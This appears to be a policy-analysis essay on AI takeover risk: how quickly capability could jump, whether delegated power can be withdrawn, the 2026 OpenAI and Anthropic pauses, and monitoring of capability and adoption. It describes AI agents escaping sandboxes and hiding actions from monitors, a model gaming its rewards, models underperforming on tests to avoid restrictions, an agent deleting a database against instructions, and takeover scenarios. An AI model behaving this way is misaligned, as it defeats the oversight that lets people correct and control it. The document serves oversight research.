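Tom Davidson estimated the size of the jump in another post on Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. Like Karnofsky, he starts from the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it. GPT-4's training probably took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token took about 10¹² operations, so the same machines could produce about three million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. If each new generation had ten times the parameters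 and ten times the training data, training would need 100 times as much computing power and running the model ten times as much. The number of tasks would then grow tenfold with each generation, reaching tens of millions for GPT-6.

Davidson then supposes that GPT-6 matches the average OpenAI researcher, with each token worth a tenth of a second of that person's thought. OpenAI's research staff would in effect grow about 100,000-fold, from a few hundred to tens of millions. His best guess is that AI would go from expert level at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily in less than a year. He assumes only that AIs doing research would make steady progress happen much faster, with no sudden break in the trend. He thinks companies could choose not to use AI this way, but would be tempted.

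His estimate of the number of tasks looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, which works out at about 22 million tasks at the same speed, compared with the millions he expected. But each of those tokens was worth much less than a tenth of a second of an expert's thought, and millions of extra researchers might not speed up research in proportion. Experiments would also limit the speedup, as they would for a superintelligence, because AI couldn't do ten years' work in one if more than a tenth of that time went on experiments that can't be sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more papers. They suspect that AI research already has this problem.

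Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, because limits outside the AI would remain. But in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become superintelligent.

Others expect a much longer gap. Davidson was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested imagining AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI that could destroy the world in the 2040s. Chess programs also improved slowly. They could compete with amateurs in the late 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. AI might also reach human level at different tasks in different years, perhaps at coding long before running a laboratory. Human-level AI would then have no single arrival date, and people would work alongside partly superhuman systems for some time.

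A longer gap would raise the risk of takeover in one way and lower it in another. If human-level AI lasted for ten years, it would have time to spread through the economy and perhaps become as deeply embedded as a takeover at that level seems to require. But people would also have ten years to use AI to secure their computer systems, watch newer models and learn how such systems behave. In the small model, the delegated share *e* would rise, while the share *a* that AIs could seize for themselves would fall. If the gap lasted only a year, the Census figure would rise by about eight percentage points at its recent pace, so human-level systems would probably never run enough of the world to take it over. But people would also have only a year to prepare for a superintelligence.

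### Which paths are plausible

Capability could stall while adoption continues. In the *Plateau* scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, developers run out of high-quality training data, agents keep failing at long tasks, and companies take years to fit AI into complicated processes. In one of its two endings, AI is just another widely used tool by 2029. The scenario has progress levelling off further in late 2026, whereas Epoch AI's index was rising faster than in the GPT-4 years. Capability could still stall later, and if it did so below human level, people could adopt AI very widely without much risk of takeover.

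A stall at about human level would be more dangerous, since it could eventually produce the deeply automated world that Christiano describes. AI would have to be able to do most people's jobs without greatly speeding up its own development. That could happen if the need for computing power or experiments held research back, or if governments restricted the training of better models but let companies use existing ones. Otherwise the stall seems unlikely to last long enough to produce that world, because AI companies can automate their own research sooner than everyone else can reorganise their work.

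At the other extreme, a superintelligence might appear in a world that uses almost no AI. This is harder to imagine now that a quarter of US firms use AI. A developer would also have to build the system without selling its predecessors or using them for much of the research, and AI companies are doing both. Still, a newly trained superintelligence could become dangerous before it had any customers of its own.

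On present evidence, the most plausible path is that AI becomes deeply embedded in AI research while remaining a fairly shallow part of most other work, and that its capability then rises faster than the rest of the economy can adapt. By then, millions of businesses would have connected some AI to their email, accounts or code, usually without letting it make important decisions. A much more capable successor could inherit those connections within weeks and might be able to do far more with them than the people who set them up intended.

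## Whether delegated power could be taken back in time

Those connections would be much less dangerous if people could cut them before a more capable successor used them. Suppose two towns let an AI run their water supply. In one, engineers can disconnect the AI and work the valves by hand within ten minutes, and they practise every month. The other scrapped its hand-operated valves years ago and would have no water for a week if it disconnected the AI. A survey of AI adoption would give the same result for both towns, but the AI has much more power over the second.

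Even ten minutes is quick enough only if the AI needs longer than that to do lasting harm. Let *n* be the time people take to notice that something is wrong, *d* the time they take to decide what to do, *w* the time they take to cut off the AI and run the function without it, and *u* the time the AI needs to use the function for a takeover. The delegated power counts towards a takeover only if

n + d + w > u

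A more capable AI can hide better, which lengthens n, and act faster, which shortens u. Dependence on the AI lengthens d, because people hesitate to cause disruption, and w, because they have to replace whatever the AI did for them.

Withdrawing delegated power in time lowers q, the share of delegated power that turns against people and that they cannot stop. In the small model, AIs three times as effective as people (with a = 0.10, under the linear law) need to keep 17% of all power to take over. If people had delegated 20%, they could prevent a takeover by withdrawing more than a sixth of that power in time. If they had delegated 40%, they would have to withdraw more than 58% of it.

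### Why withdrawal might become impractical

In MIRI's essay on takeover, a small team of researchers discovers a threat to humanity that would go away if everyone turned off the internet for three days. Engineers could do that, but getting governments to agree would be hard, since no institution has the trust of both the American left and the American right, let alone of Europe, Russia and China. A shutdown would cause deaths and cost a great deal of money, so people would organise against it, and some would claim the researchers had invented the threat. The essay concludes that an emergency shutdown of AI would meet the same opposition.

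People would also judge the harm from a shutdown against whatever they had become used to. If a hospital used AI to go from saving 100 patients a week to saving 200, removing the AI would only return it to a standard that everyone had recently accepted, but 100 more people would die each week. A two-week precautionary shutdown would mean 200 additional deaths, or more if the staff had forgotten how they used to work.

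As a shutdown becomes more costly, a government would need stronger evidence of a takeover attempt before it acted. A shutdown that is sure to work is worth its cost when the probability that the AIs are attempting a takeover is greater than the cost of the shutdown divided by the loss from a takeover. If a shutdown would cost 1% as much as a takeover, the probability needs to be above 1%. If it would cost 20% as much, the probability needs to be above 20%, or above 40% if the shutdown has only an even chance of working. An AI that behaved well until it attempted a takeover might never raise that much suspicion.

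*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how taking power back from AI could keep getting harder. In its account, as in MIRI's essay, competition keeps pushing companies to use more AI, and systems that started by writing emails end up running supply chains that no person could manage. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, until nobody can separate essential services from AI without risking collapse, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement". A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched by one that hadn't. All this can happen without anyone seizing power, because each step looks sensible when people take it.

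These are predictions with little evidence behind them, and some of the problems they describe look easier to avoid than others. A country can keep its nurses and engineers in practice if it is willing to pay. But if AI gives armies as large an advantage as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, an army without AI will not be able to match one that has it, however much it trains. Defence would therefore probably be the hardest area to withdraw AI from, even for a careful government.

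The MIRI argument applies best to a shutdown that has to happen everywhere at once. A bank can remove its own AI without Beijing's agreement, and people could stop a takeover by withdrawing only enough power to leave the AIs too weak to win. States could also use force without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat already restrains the major powers. Sabotage suits a training project in a few known buildings, but if the AIs there already ran a country's hospitals, destroying their servers would do the same damage that made people reluctant to switch them off.

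### Keeping a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki think switching an AI off is a practical safeguard in many settings, but only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. Stopping one system may also fail to stop what it set in motion, because other programs or people may already have acted on its output.

Dependence on an AI creates strong pressure to keep it running, but that outcome doesn't seem inevitable. A legal right to withdraw the AI is of little use if nobody can run the service without it. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and tested procedures for switching over would make an interruption less disruptive.

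A backup's independence from the AI it would replace matters a lot. A bank whose backup for one AI is another AI built on the same model could lose both at once. Human staff are more independent, but they can serve as a backup only if they stay in practice. A grid operator whose engineers ran the network without AI for one day a month would give up about a thirtieth of what the AI saved, and would learn how well its engineers could cope. Its shareholders might see only the lost savings, so a regulator would probably have to require these days without AI.

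Such a drill measures how long withdrawal takes when the AI cooperates. An AI attempting a takeover could change passwords, corrupt backups or warn other copies, so withdrawal would probably take longer than it did in the drill.

Automatic limits can shorten the other two delays, noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a warning sign can trigger a precautionary shutdown before anyone understands the problem. AI companies began to rely on such limits in 2026, after a summer in which their own agents broke into real organisations.

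### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work that year, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The table relies on the companies' own accounts in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and on an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

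| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | from July, resuming piece by piece |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
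| Anthropic | changes to the environments in which it trains models | about a month from April |
| Anthropic | outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models | resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | higher-risk training environments | several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

Neither company said how much these pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. It also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In the spring, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability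 and privacy work and paused most new product features.

In February, Anthropic also threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, because the model had started gaming its rewards, and resumed from a saved copy that hadn't learned to. Few other users of AI could undo three days of an AI's work so completely. A bank can't recall the loans its AI approved last week, and a hospital can't undo the treatment its AI chose.

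The July pause came too late to stop the attack that prompted it, because the attack had wound down about a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Noticing was the slowest step. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a problem within 30 minutes. If this works, noticing and deciding would together take about an hour.

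Delegated power can be taken back in time only if the monitors see what the agents do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This gives some reassurance about the agents it tested, but less about more capable ones.

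OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the AI running. A hospital would find it very hard to adopt the same rule, since a false alarm could kill patients. OpenAI owned the computers, employed the people who would stop them and bore most of the cost of stopping, and no patient or soldier was relying on a training run. To take back delegated power, society would have to withdraw AI from thousands of organisations with different owners, and the withdrawal would often hurt people who hadn't ordered it.

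The September pause may be the most useful of these cases because it covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. AI is most deeply embedded in AI companies, and OpenAI's researchers presumably had to work without their strongest models for 11 days. If the company measured how much its research slowed down, it would have a direct estimate of its dependence, of the kind needed to assess Cotra's milestones.

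All these pauses were also short. A company that stopped for a year would worry about its rivals, and Axios notes that in February Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which it can do alone, from pacing across the field, which needs governments and companies to coordinate in a way that others can verify. The pauses are evidence that a company can pace itself, but we can learn very little from them about pacing across the field, which is described as so unlikely in the MIRI essay.

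### Removing one company's AI from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense is a better test of whether AI can be withdrawn from work that other people depend on. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company had objected to the military using its model Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months from 27 February to stop using Claude. Claude was already part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which passed data to Claude and other language models to help identify potential targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline.

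The department missed the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department confirmed about eight months after the designation that it had stopped. People familiar with the matter said the military was still using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of the BBC's report. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it can be to remove such systems once they are integrated.

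Hegseth had the authority to order the removal and wanted it done, but it still took about eight months. This is weak evidence of how long removal would take in an emergency, because nobody has explained the delay and the two sides were fighting in court for much of the time. An official who believed that Claude was about to turn on its users could presumably have disconnected it within hours and accepted the loss to intelligence work. The long delay came from wanting to remove the AI while keeping that work running. During a war, however, losing that work may be dangerous enough that nobody would disconnect the AI immediately on a suspicion.

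The department also replaced Claude rather than going back to working without AI. It signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute, and some parts of the military started using OpenAI's tools more widely. Replacement is a good response if people distrust one company's model, but it doesn't help if they fear that all the leading models might defect together. The replacements would then be under suspicion too, and the department would have to fall back on people and older software.

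### Harm without a takeover attempt

Some researchers think that handing over too much power to AIs could be disastrous even if no AI ever tried to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki describe gradual disempowerment as a passive loss of control that has gone so far that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. This could happen without any single catastrophic event, and people might remain alive and prosperous throughout.

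Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Each is survivable, but together they weaken political institutions, markets and people's trust in one another. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, and civilisation does not recover.

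Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much accumulated damage would be too much, and leaves setting such thresholds to other work. Her account also needs a reason why the collapse would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that severe past disasters did not rule out recovery, and that a long period without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible. Gradual disempowerment might not be permanent either, since people who had stopped making decisions might start again if they became unhappy enough with the results.

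If either account is right, required delegation doesn't capture the whole danger, because R(c) concerns only whether a takeover attempt would succeed, and harm could occur without one. There would be a second threshold, the amount of embedding beyond which people could no longer recover their position. Greater capability lowers R(c) but wouldn't obviously lower this threshold, though it would bring people to it sooner by giving them more reasons to hand things over. Even mediocre AI could take people past the threshold if they relied on it everywhere. A stall in capability below human level, which would make a takeover unlikely, would offer much less protection against this second danger.

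The accumulative harms could also make a takeover easier. If they halved the human side's effectiveness, the delegation required by AIs three times as effective as people would fall from 17% to 5% in the small model.

If no AI were hostile, none would hide its plans or resist removal. People could then take functions back one at a time over many years, and a successful drill would be reasonably good evidence that a real withdrawal would work. But there would be no attack to detect and no obvious day to begin. A hospital, for example, would always have a reason to delay, because it could save more patients that week by leaving its AI in place.

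## Whether to monitor capability, adoption or both

The US Department of Defense took about eight months to replace one company's AI. A government that wanted to reduce its dependence on AI would therefore have to start long before a takeover became possible. To know when to start, it would need to compare how much power people had delegated to AI systems with how much those systems would need to take over. Adoption surveys give a rough idea of the first amount. Capability tests help estimate the second, because it falls as the systems improve.

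### The safety margin

The safety margin, M, is required delegation minus actual delegation:

M = R(c) − e

While M is above zero, a takeover attempt would fail. M shrinks when AI systems become more capable, which lowers R, and when people give them more power, which raises e.

The model from earlier can show how capability and adoption combine. Suppose that at the start of a year, AI systems use power as well as people do and can seize a twentieth of the power people haven't given them. By the end of the year, they use power three times as well and can seize a tenth. Meanwhile, people hand over another 5% of the world's power.

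| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required delegation | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.30 |
| Actual delegation | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Safety margin | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.35 |

Capability accounts for 30 of the 35 points lost from the margin. An official who watched only adoption would have seen it rise from 10% to 15% and probably concluded that the danger was years away. That would have been right if capability had not changed, because adoption growing by five points a year would have taken more than seven years to use up the original margin. At the new level of capability, the same growth would use up the remaining margin in about four months.

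Now suppose capability stalls at the starting level, so required delegation stays at 0.47. Over ten years people hand over freight, policing and most military drones to AI, and actual delegation rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The margin again falls from 0.37 to 0.02, but this time entirely because of adoption, and the capability tests would give the same results every year.

Each point of adoption reduces the margin by one point, but the effect of a gain in capability varies. If AIs can seize a tenth of the power they don't hold, going from as effective as people to twice as effective reduces the margin by 18 points. Going from six to nine times as effective reduces it by only five, because the margin is already small by then. So in this model, capability affects the margin most in the years around human level.

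Low adoption mostly delays the danger. If people had delegated 15% of all power to AIs, the AIs would win once they were about 3.3 times as effective as people. At 5%, they would have to be about 5.9 times as effective. If their effectiveness doubled every year, delegating 5% instead of 15% would delay the danger by about ten months. That delay is useful, but small for giving up two-thirds of the AI in use.

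A table like this can't show the real margin, since its inputs are invented. Even with the inputs fixed, the margin depends on how conflict works and how many AIs defect. At the end of the example year, it would be 0.15 under Lanchester's square law and 0.18 if only half the AIs defected under the linear law. If numbers had the weakest effect that past battles suggest, it would be −0.07, and the AIs could already win. Better adoption data would not settle which of these assumptions is right, but it would still help to know which way the margin is moving and why.

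### What each kind of monitoring misses

Adoption figures miss a capable system that only its developer uses. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A survey of businesses that week would have found no Astra customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work), and external deployment. Business surveys cover external deployment and count a developer's activity in the first two stages as at most one firm's response. Yet a model can help design its successor during internal deployment, and AI agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

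A low world average for AI adoption could also hide a country that already ran its ports and police on AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with less than a tenth in many poorer countries. They note that data on adoption by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States.

Capability tests don't detect the danger from an ordinary AI system put in charge of weapons or a power grid. Stix and colleagues describe two incidents that show this on a tiny scale. An AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator agent, asked only to find the cheapest option, bought it. Neither mistake took much skill. The first system would have done no damage with read-only access to the database, but if it had controlled circuit breakers, a similar mistake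 might have blacked out a city. Its scores on capability tests would have been the same either way.

Tests can also understate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would have a strong reason to score badly, so the true margin could be smaller than the measured one.

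### Thresholds in company policy

AI companies have written most of the existing capability thresholds themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Critical rule therefore covers unreleased models, which adoption figures miss.

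The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the areas with established thresholds. The framework counts a danger as a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable is sensible for a rule that staff have to apply, but it means that a danger nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold.

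In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI takes this to mean that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what Astra could do under favourable conditions, and how close a particular copy comes to them depends on what somebody has connected it to.

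Companies also draw their lines in different places. Stix and colleagues compare two thresholds for AI research as they stood in 2025:

- Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.
- Google DeepMind's was that a system had already been used to speed up AI development, and that progress had become substantially faster than in the past.

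A model could cross Anthropic's threshold on the day it finished training, because that threshold is based on ability. Google DeepMind's is based on results, so a model could cross it only after people had used it widely enough to change the pace of research. In effect, it measures adoption inside one company as well as capability. Two equally capable models could cross the two thresholds months apart.

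AI companies can change their own safety rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing its framework. A government that relied on company thresholds would need to keep its own record of what each version required, or it could mistake a change in the rules for a change in the models.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) covers a 30 November post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before building anything beyond each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improve.

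They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words (strictly, tokens) that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can calculate it easily, and a model trying to look weak would find it harder to fake than an exam, because the developer can read the probabilities directly.

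Perplexity has serious problems as a basis for limits, though. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, and the measure fails to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published results for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also measures text prediction, which is far removed from the ability to win a struggle for power. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly at hacking if one had much more training in it.

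The first limit would be on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is arguably a better choice than perplexity because it directly affects how long people would take to notice a problem. OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a fall in monitorability would be an early sign that people were losing the ability to take power back.

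### Thresholds in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold for capability and a criterion for reach. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

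The presumption is easy to apply, because a company knows roughly how much computing power it has used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer can then argue that the label shouldn't apply to the model.

The 10²⁵-operation presumption is now a very coarse measure of capability. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, probably already took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the presumption treats it much like the models of late 2026. Karnofsky's calculation of how many copies a developer could run assumed 10³⁰ operations for human-level AI, which is 100,000 times the threshold. The threshold also counts only computing power used in training, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve by using more computing power when they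 answer. A regulator can use the presumption to decide which developers to watch, but not to tell whether the safety margin is shrinking.

A model that a company uses only internally is a harder case. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a developer builds into its own systems for purely internal work. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the rules by keeping such a model to itself. But the rules may not apply to a model that a company uses only in offices outside the EU.

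The Commission considers a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Recital 111 also lists other criteria, including the number of end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission's advice on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so the Act does take into account what a model can act on.

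Under the EU AI Act's count of business users, 10,000 businesses that use a model to polish emails count as much as 10,000 that let it make payments. A model that ran one country's whole power grid might have a single business user. The Act's criteria on autonomy and tools also concern the model in general, so they don't cover whether a particular bank lets it approve loans.

| Instrument | What it records | What it leaves out |
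| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | what a model could do with the right tools and access | who has given it those tools |
| OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits | how well a model predicts text | skill at particular tasks, and any use of the model |
| The AI Act's 10²⁵ operations | computing power used in training | gains made after training, and any use of the model |
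| The AI Act's 10,000 business users | how many firms can use a model | what they let it do |
| Surveys of firms | how many firms use any AI | which model, and what they let it do |

None of these instruments records how much authority AI systems have over particular functions, which machines and weapons they control, or which functions share an underlying model. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems come closer, because they apply to particular uses and provide for a database of such systems, which might become part of a register of functions. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the functions that would matter most in a takeover.

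### The case for acting on deployment first

Since these thresholds are so crude, it might seem better to focus on where people deploy AI. Stix and colleagues recommend this for now, using their framework of deployment contexts, affordances and permissions. They would prefer a framework that also covered capabilities, but they think researchers know too little to build one.

Even when researchers agree that an ability is dangerous, they disagree about what it consists of. Many count "autonomous replication and adaptation" as dangerous, for instance, but some doubt that an AI would have to copy itself to pose that danger. Thresholds also usually cover one ability at a time, although two moderate abilities might be dangerous together.

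A government can keep an AI from controlling nuclear weapons, or withhold permissions that an assistant's job doesn't require, without resolving any of this. It can also check whether somebody has obeyed such a rule. This argument seems right, though limited, and it is the strongest reason not to wait for better tests.

Stix and colleagues don't expect such limits to hold forever. They predict that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People could create this state by giving AI systems too many resources and permissions, perhaps because their competitors were doing the same. An AI could also create it by getting around its limits.

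In the small model, people enter a similar state when the safety margin reaches zero. The states differ because Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" more broadly than "takeover". Most of the concrete scenarios they reviewed involve "bounded" loss of control, in which the damage is great but people can eventually contain it. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, slowing hospitals and ports to a crawl, and resists removal while people gradually recover. An AI would need less power for that than for a takeover, so the state of vulnerability would probably come before the safety margin for takeover reached zero.

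The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a failure not caused by the AI having the wrong goals. For example, some older language models, when asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare in their training. That was harmless in a chatbot, but a pure malfunction in a system running a power grid could cause a disaster. It still would not be a takeover, which requires AI systems to seize power.

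Because the risk changes with every new model or permission, Stix and colleagues compare each deployment in this state to a roll of the dice. They conclude that loss of control would very probably happen eventually. If each deployment had an independent 1% chance of triggering it, 50 deployments would have a chance of about 39%, and several hundred would make it almost certain. But the chance might fall as people learned from each deployment. If it started at 1% and halved every time, the total chance would stay below 2% however many deployments there were. Their conclusion therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, which is as uncertain as the capability thresholds they wanted to avoid.

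Bengio and colleagues prioritize neither capability nor deployment. If loss of control requires all three of their factors (capability, propensity and opportunity), removing any one would prevent it. In principle, a government could target whichever was easiest to control, and permissions look easier to control than capability or propensity.

This would work if the three were independent, but a capable enough system can change its own environment. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee. Agents already got around limits on a small scale in the Hugging Face attack, where they had an internet connection and a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have. OpenAI now warns against relying on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and it considers both a model's capabilities and its access when judging whether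 its protections are sufficient.

In the small model, a limit on delegation would have to become stricter as AIs became more effective. Once AIs were nine times as effective as people and could seize a tenth of the power they didn't hold, no limit would be strict enough to prevent a takeover. Even a government with excellent deployment rules would have to test capability to know when to tighten the rules and when they no longer worked.

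Deployment limits can still help despite the counter-argument, because some of them also reduce how much power an AI could seize. OpenAI, for instance, now trains its frontier models without live internet access. For AIs three times as effective as people, halving the share they could seize, from a tenth to a twentieth, would raise the required delegation from 17% to 21%. That would nearly offset the five points of adoption in the example year without taking AI away from anyone.

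### What a joint indicator would record

The proposal that follows is an inference from the small model, not something any of these sources recommend. A joint indicator would start with the underlying model, because that is what connects test results to the functions that AI performs. For each model, it would record:

- how well it does at breaking into systems, recruiting people, earning money, copying itself and AI research, and what tools it had in the tests
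- whether its developer uses it internally, and how much of the developer's research it leads
- which important functions run on it or on close relatives, how much authority it has in each, and which machines it controls
- how quickly people could take those functions back, according to the latest drill

The last two entries would come from a register of functions of the kind described earlier. Combining them with the test results would reveal risks that neither reveals alone. Suppose people have delegated 15% of all power, with 9% going to model A, 4% to model B and 2% to others, and a takeover would require 17%. If only A defected, the margin would be 8 points. If the register then revealed that A and B were versions of the same underlying model and might defect together, the margin would fall to 4 points, even though adoption and test scores had not changed.

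It seems better to leave propensity out of the indicator. Developers should still test whether their models want to misbehave, but a model planning a treacherous turn would pass. If good results on such tests raised the margin, the indicator would be most reassuring when a model was hiding such a plan, which is the case it was meant to detect.

The indicator should be a range, calculated under different assumptions about conflict and about how many AIs would defect. If the margin fell under every set of assumptions for two quarters in a row, that would be informative even if nobody trusted its absolute values.

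How often to update the margin depends on how quickly it can fall and how long people take to respond. In the example year, if capability and adoption rose steadily, the margin would fall from 0.37 to quarterly readings of 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02, with more than half of the drop in the first six months. Annual readings would show a comfortable 0.37 and then 0.02, which would already be an emergency.

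A government could start withdrawing AI, or slowing its development, when the margin is smaller than its monthly fall multiplied by the number of months a response takes. In the example, the margin falls by about 0.03 a month. If a response took eight months, as the Pentagon's did, the government would have to start when the margin reached 0.24, just after the first quarterly reading. A government that could respond in one month could wait until the margin reached 0.03. Practising withdrawal would shorten the response, so people could use more AI for longer at the same level of safety.

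Different entries would need different schedules. Developers could update the test results before using a new model internally, after any large improvement, and at least every quarter. Yearly testing would be too slow. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI agents as still unable to operate autonomously for long periods, but by May METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

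The entries on functions could mostly be reviewed once a year, as long as organisations reported immediately when they changed the underlying model or gave it more authority. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend reassessing deployments at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Functions that depend on human skill would need more frequent checks. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. A hospital's drill from last year might therefore overstate how well its staff would cope without AI today.

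In an experiment with 2,784 people who were checking an AI's suggestions, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A bank that wants to know how many errors its staff would catch should therefore plant some on a busy day without warning them, because a test during a quiet training session would probably overestimate the number.

Much of this information would be hard to collect. Developers don't always know what their customers use a model for, and customers don't always know which model is inside the product they bought. Armies would refuse to publish their entries, and companies might describe an AI that makes decisions as one that only gives advice. A regulator could start with a short list of functions, such as power grids, payments, telecommunications and AI research, and add others later. It would learn more about the margin from even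 a rough entry for each function than from another survey of how many firms use a chatbot.

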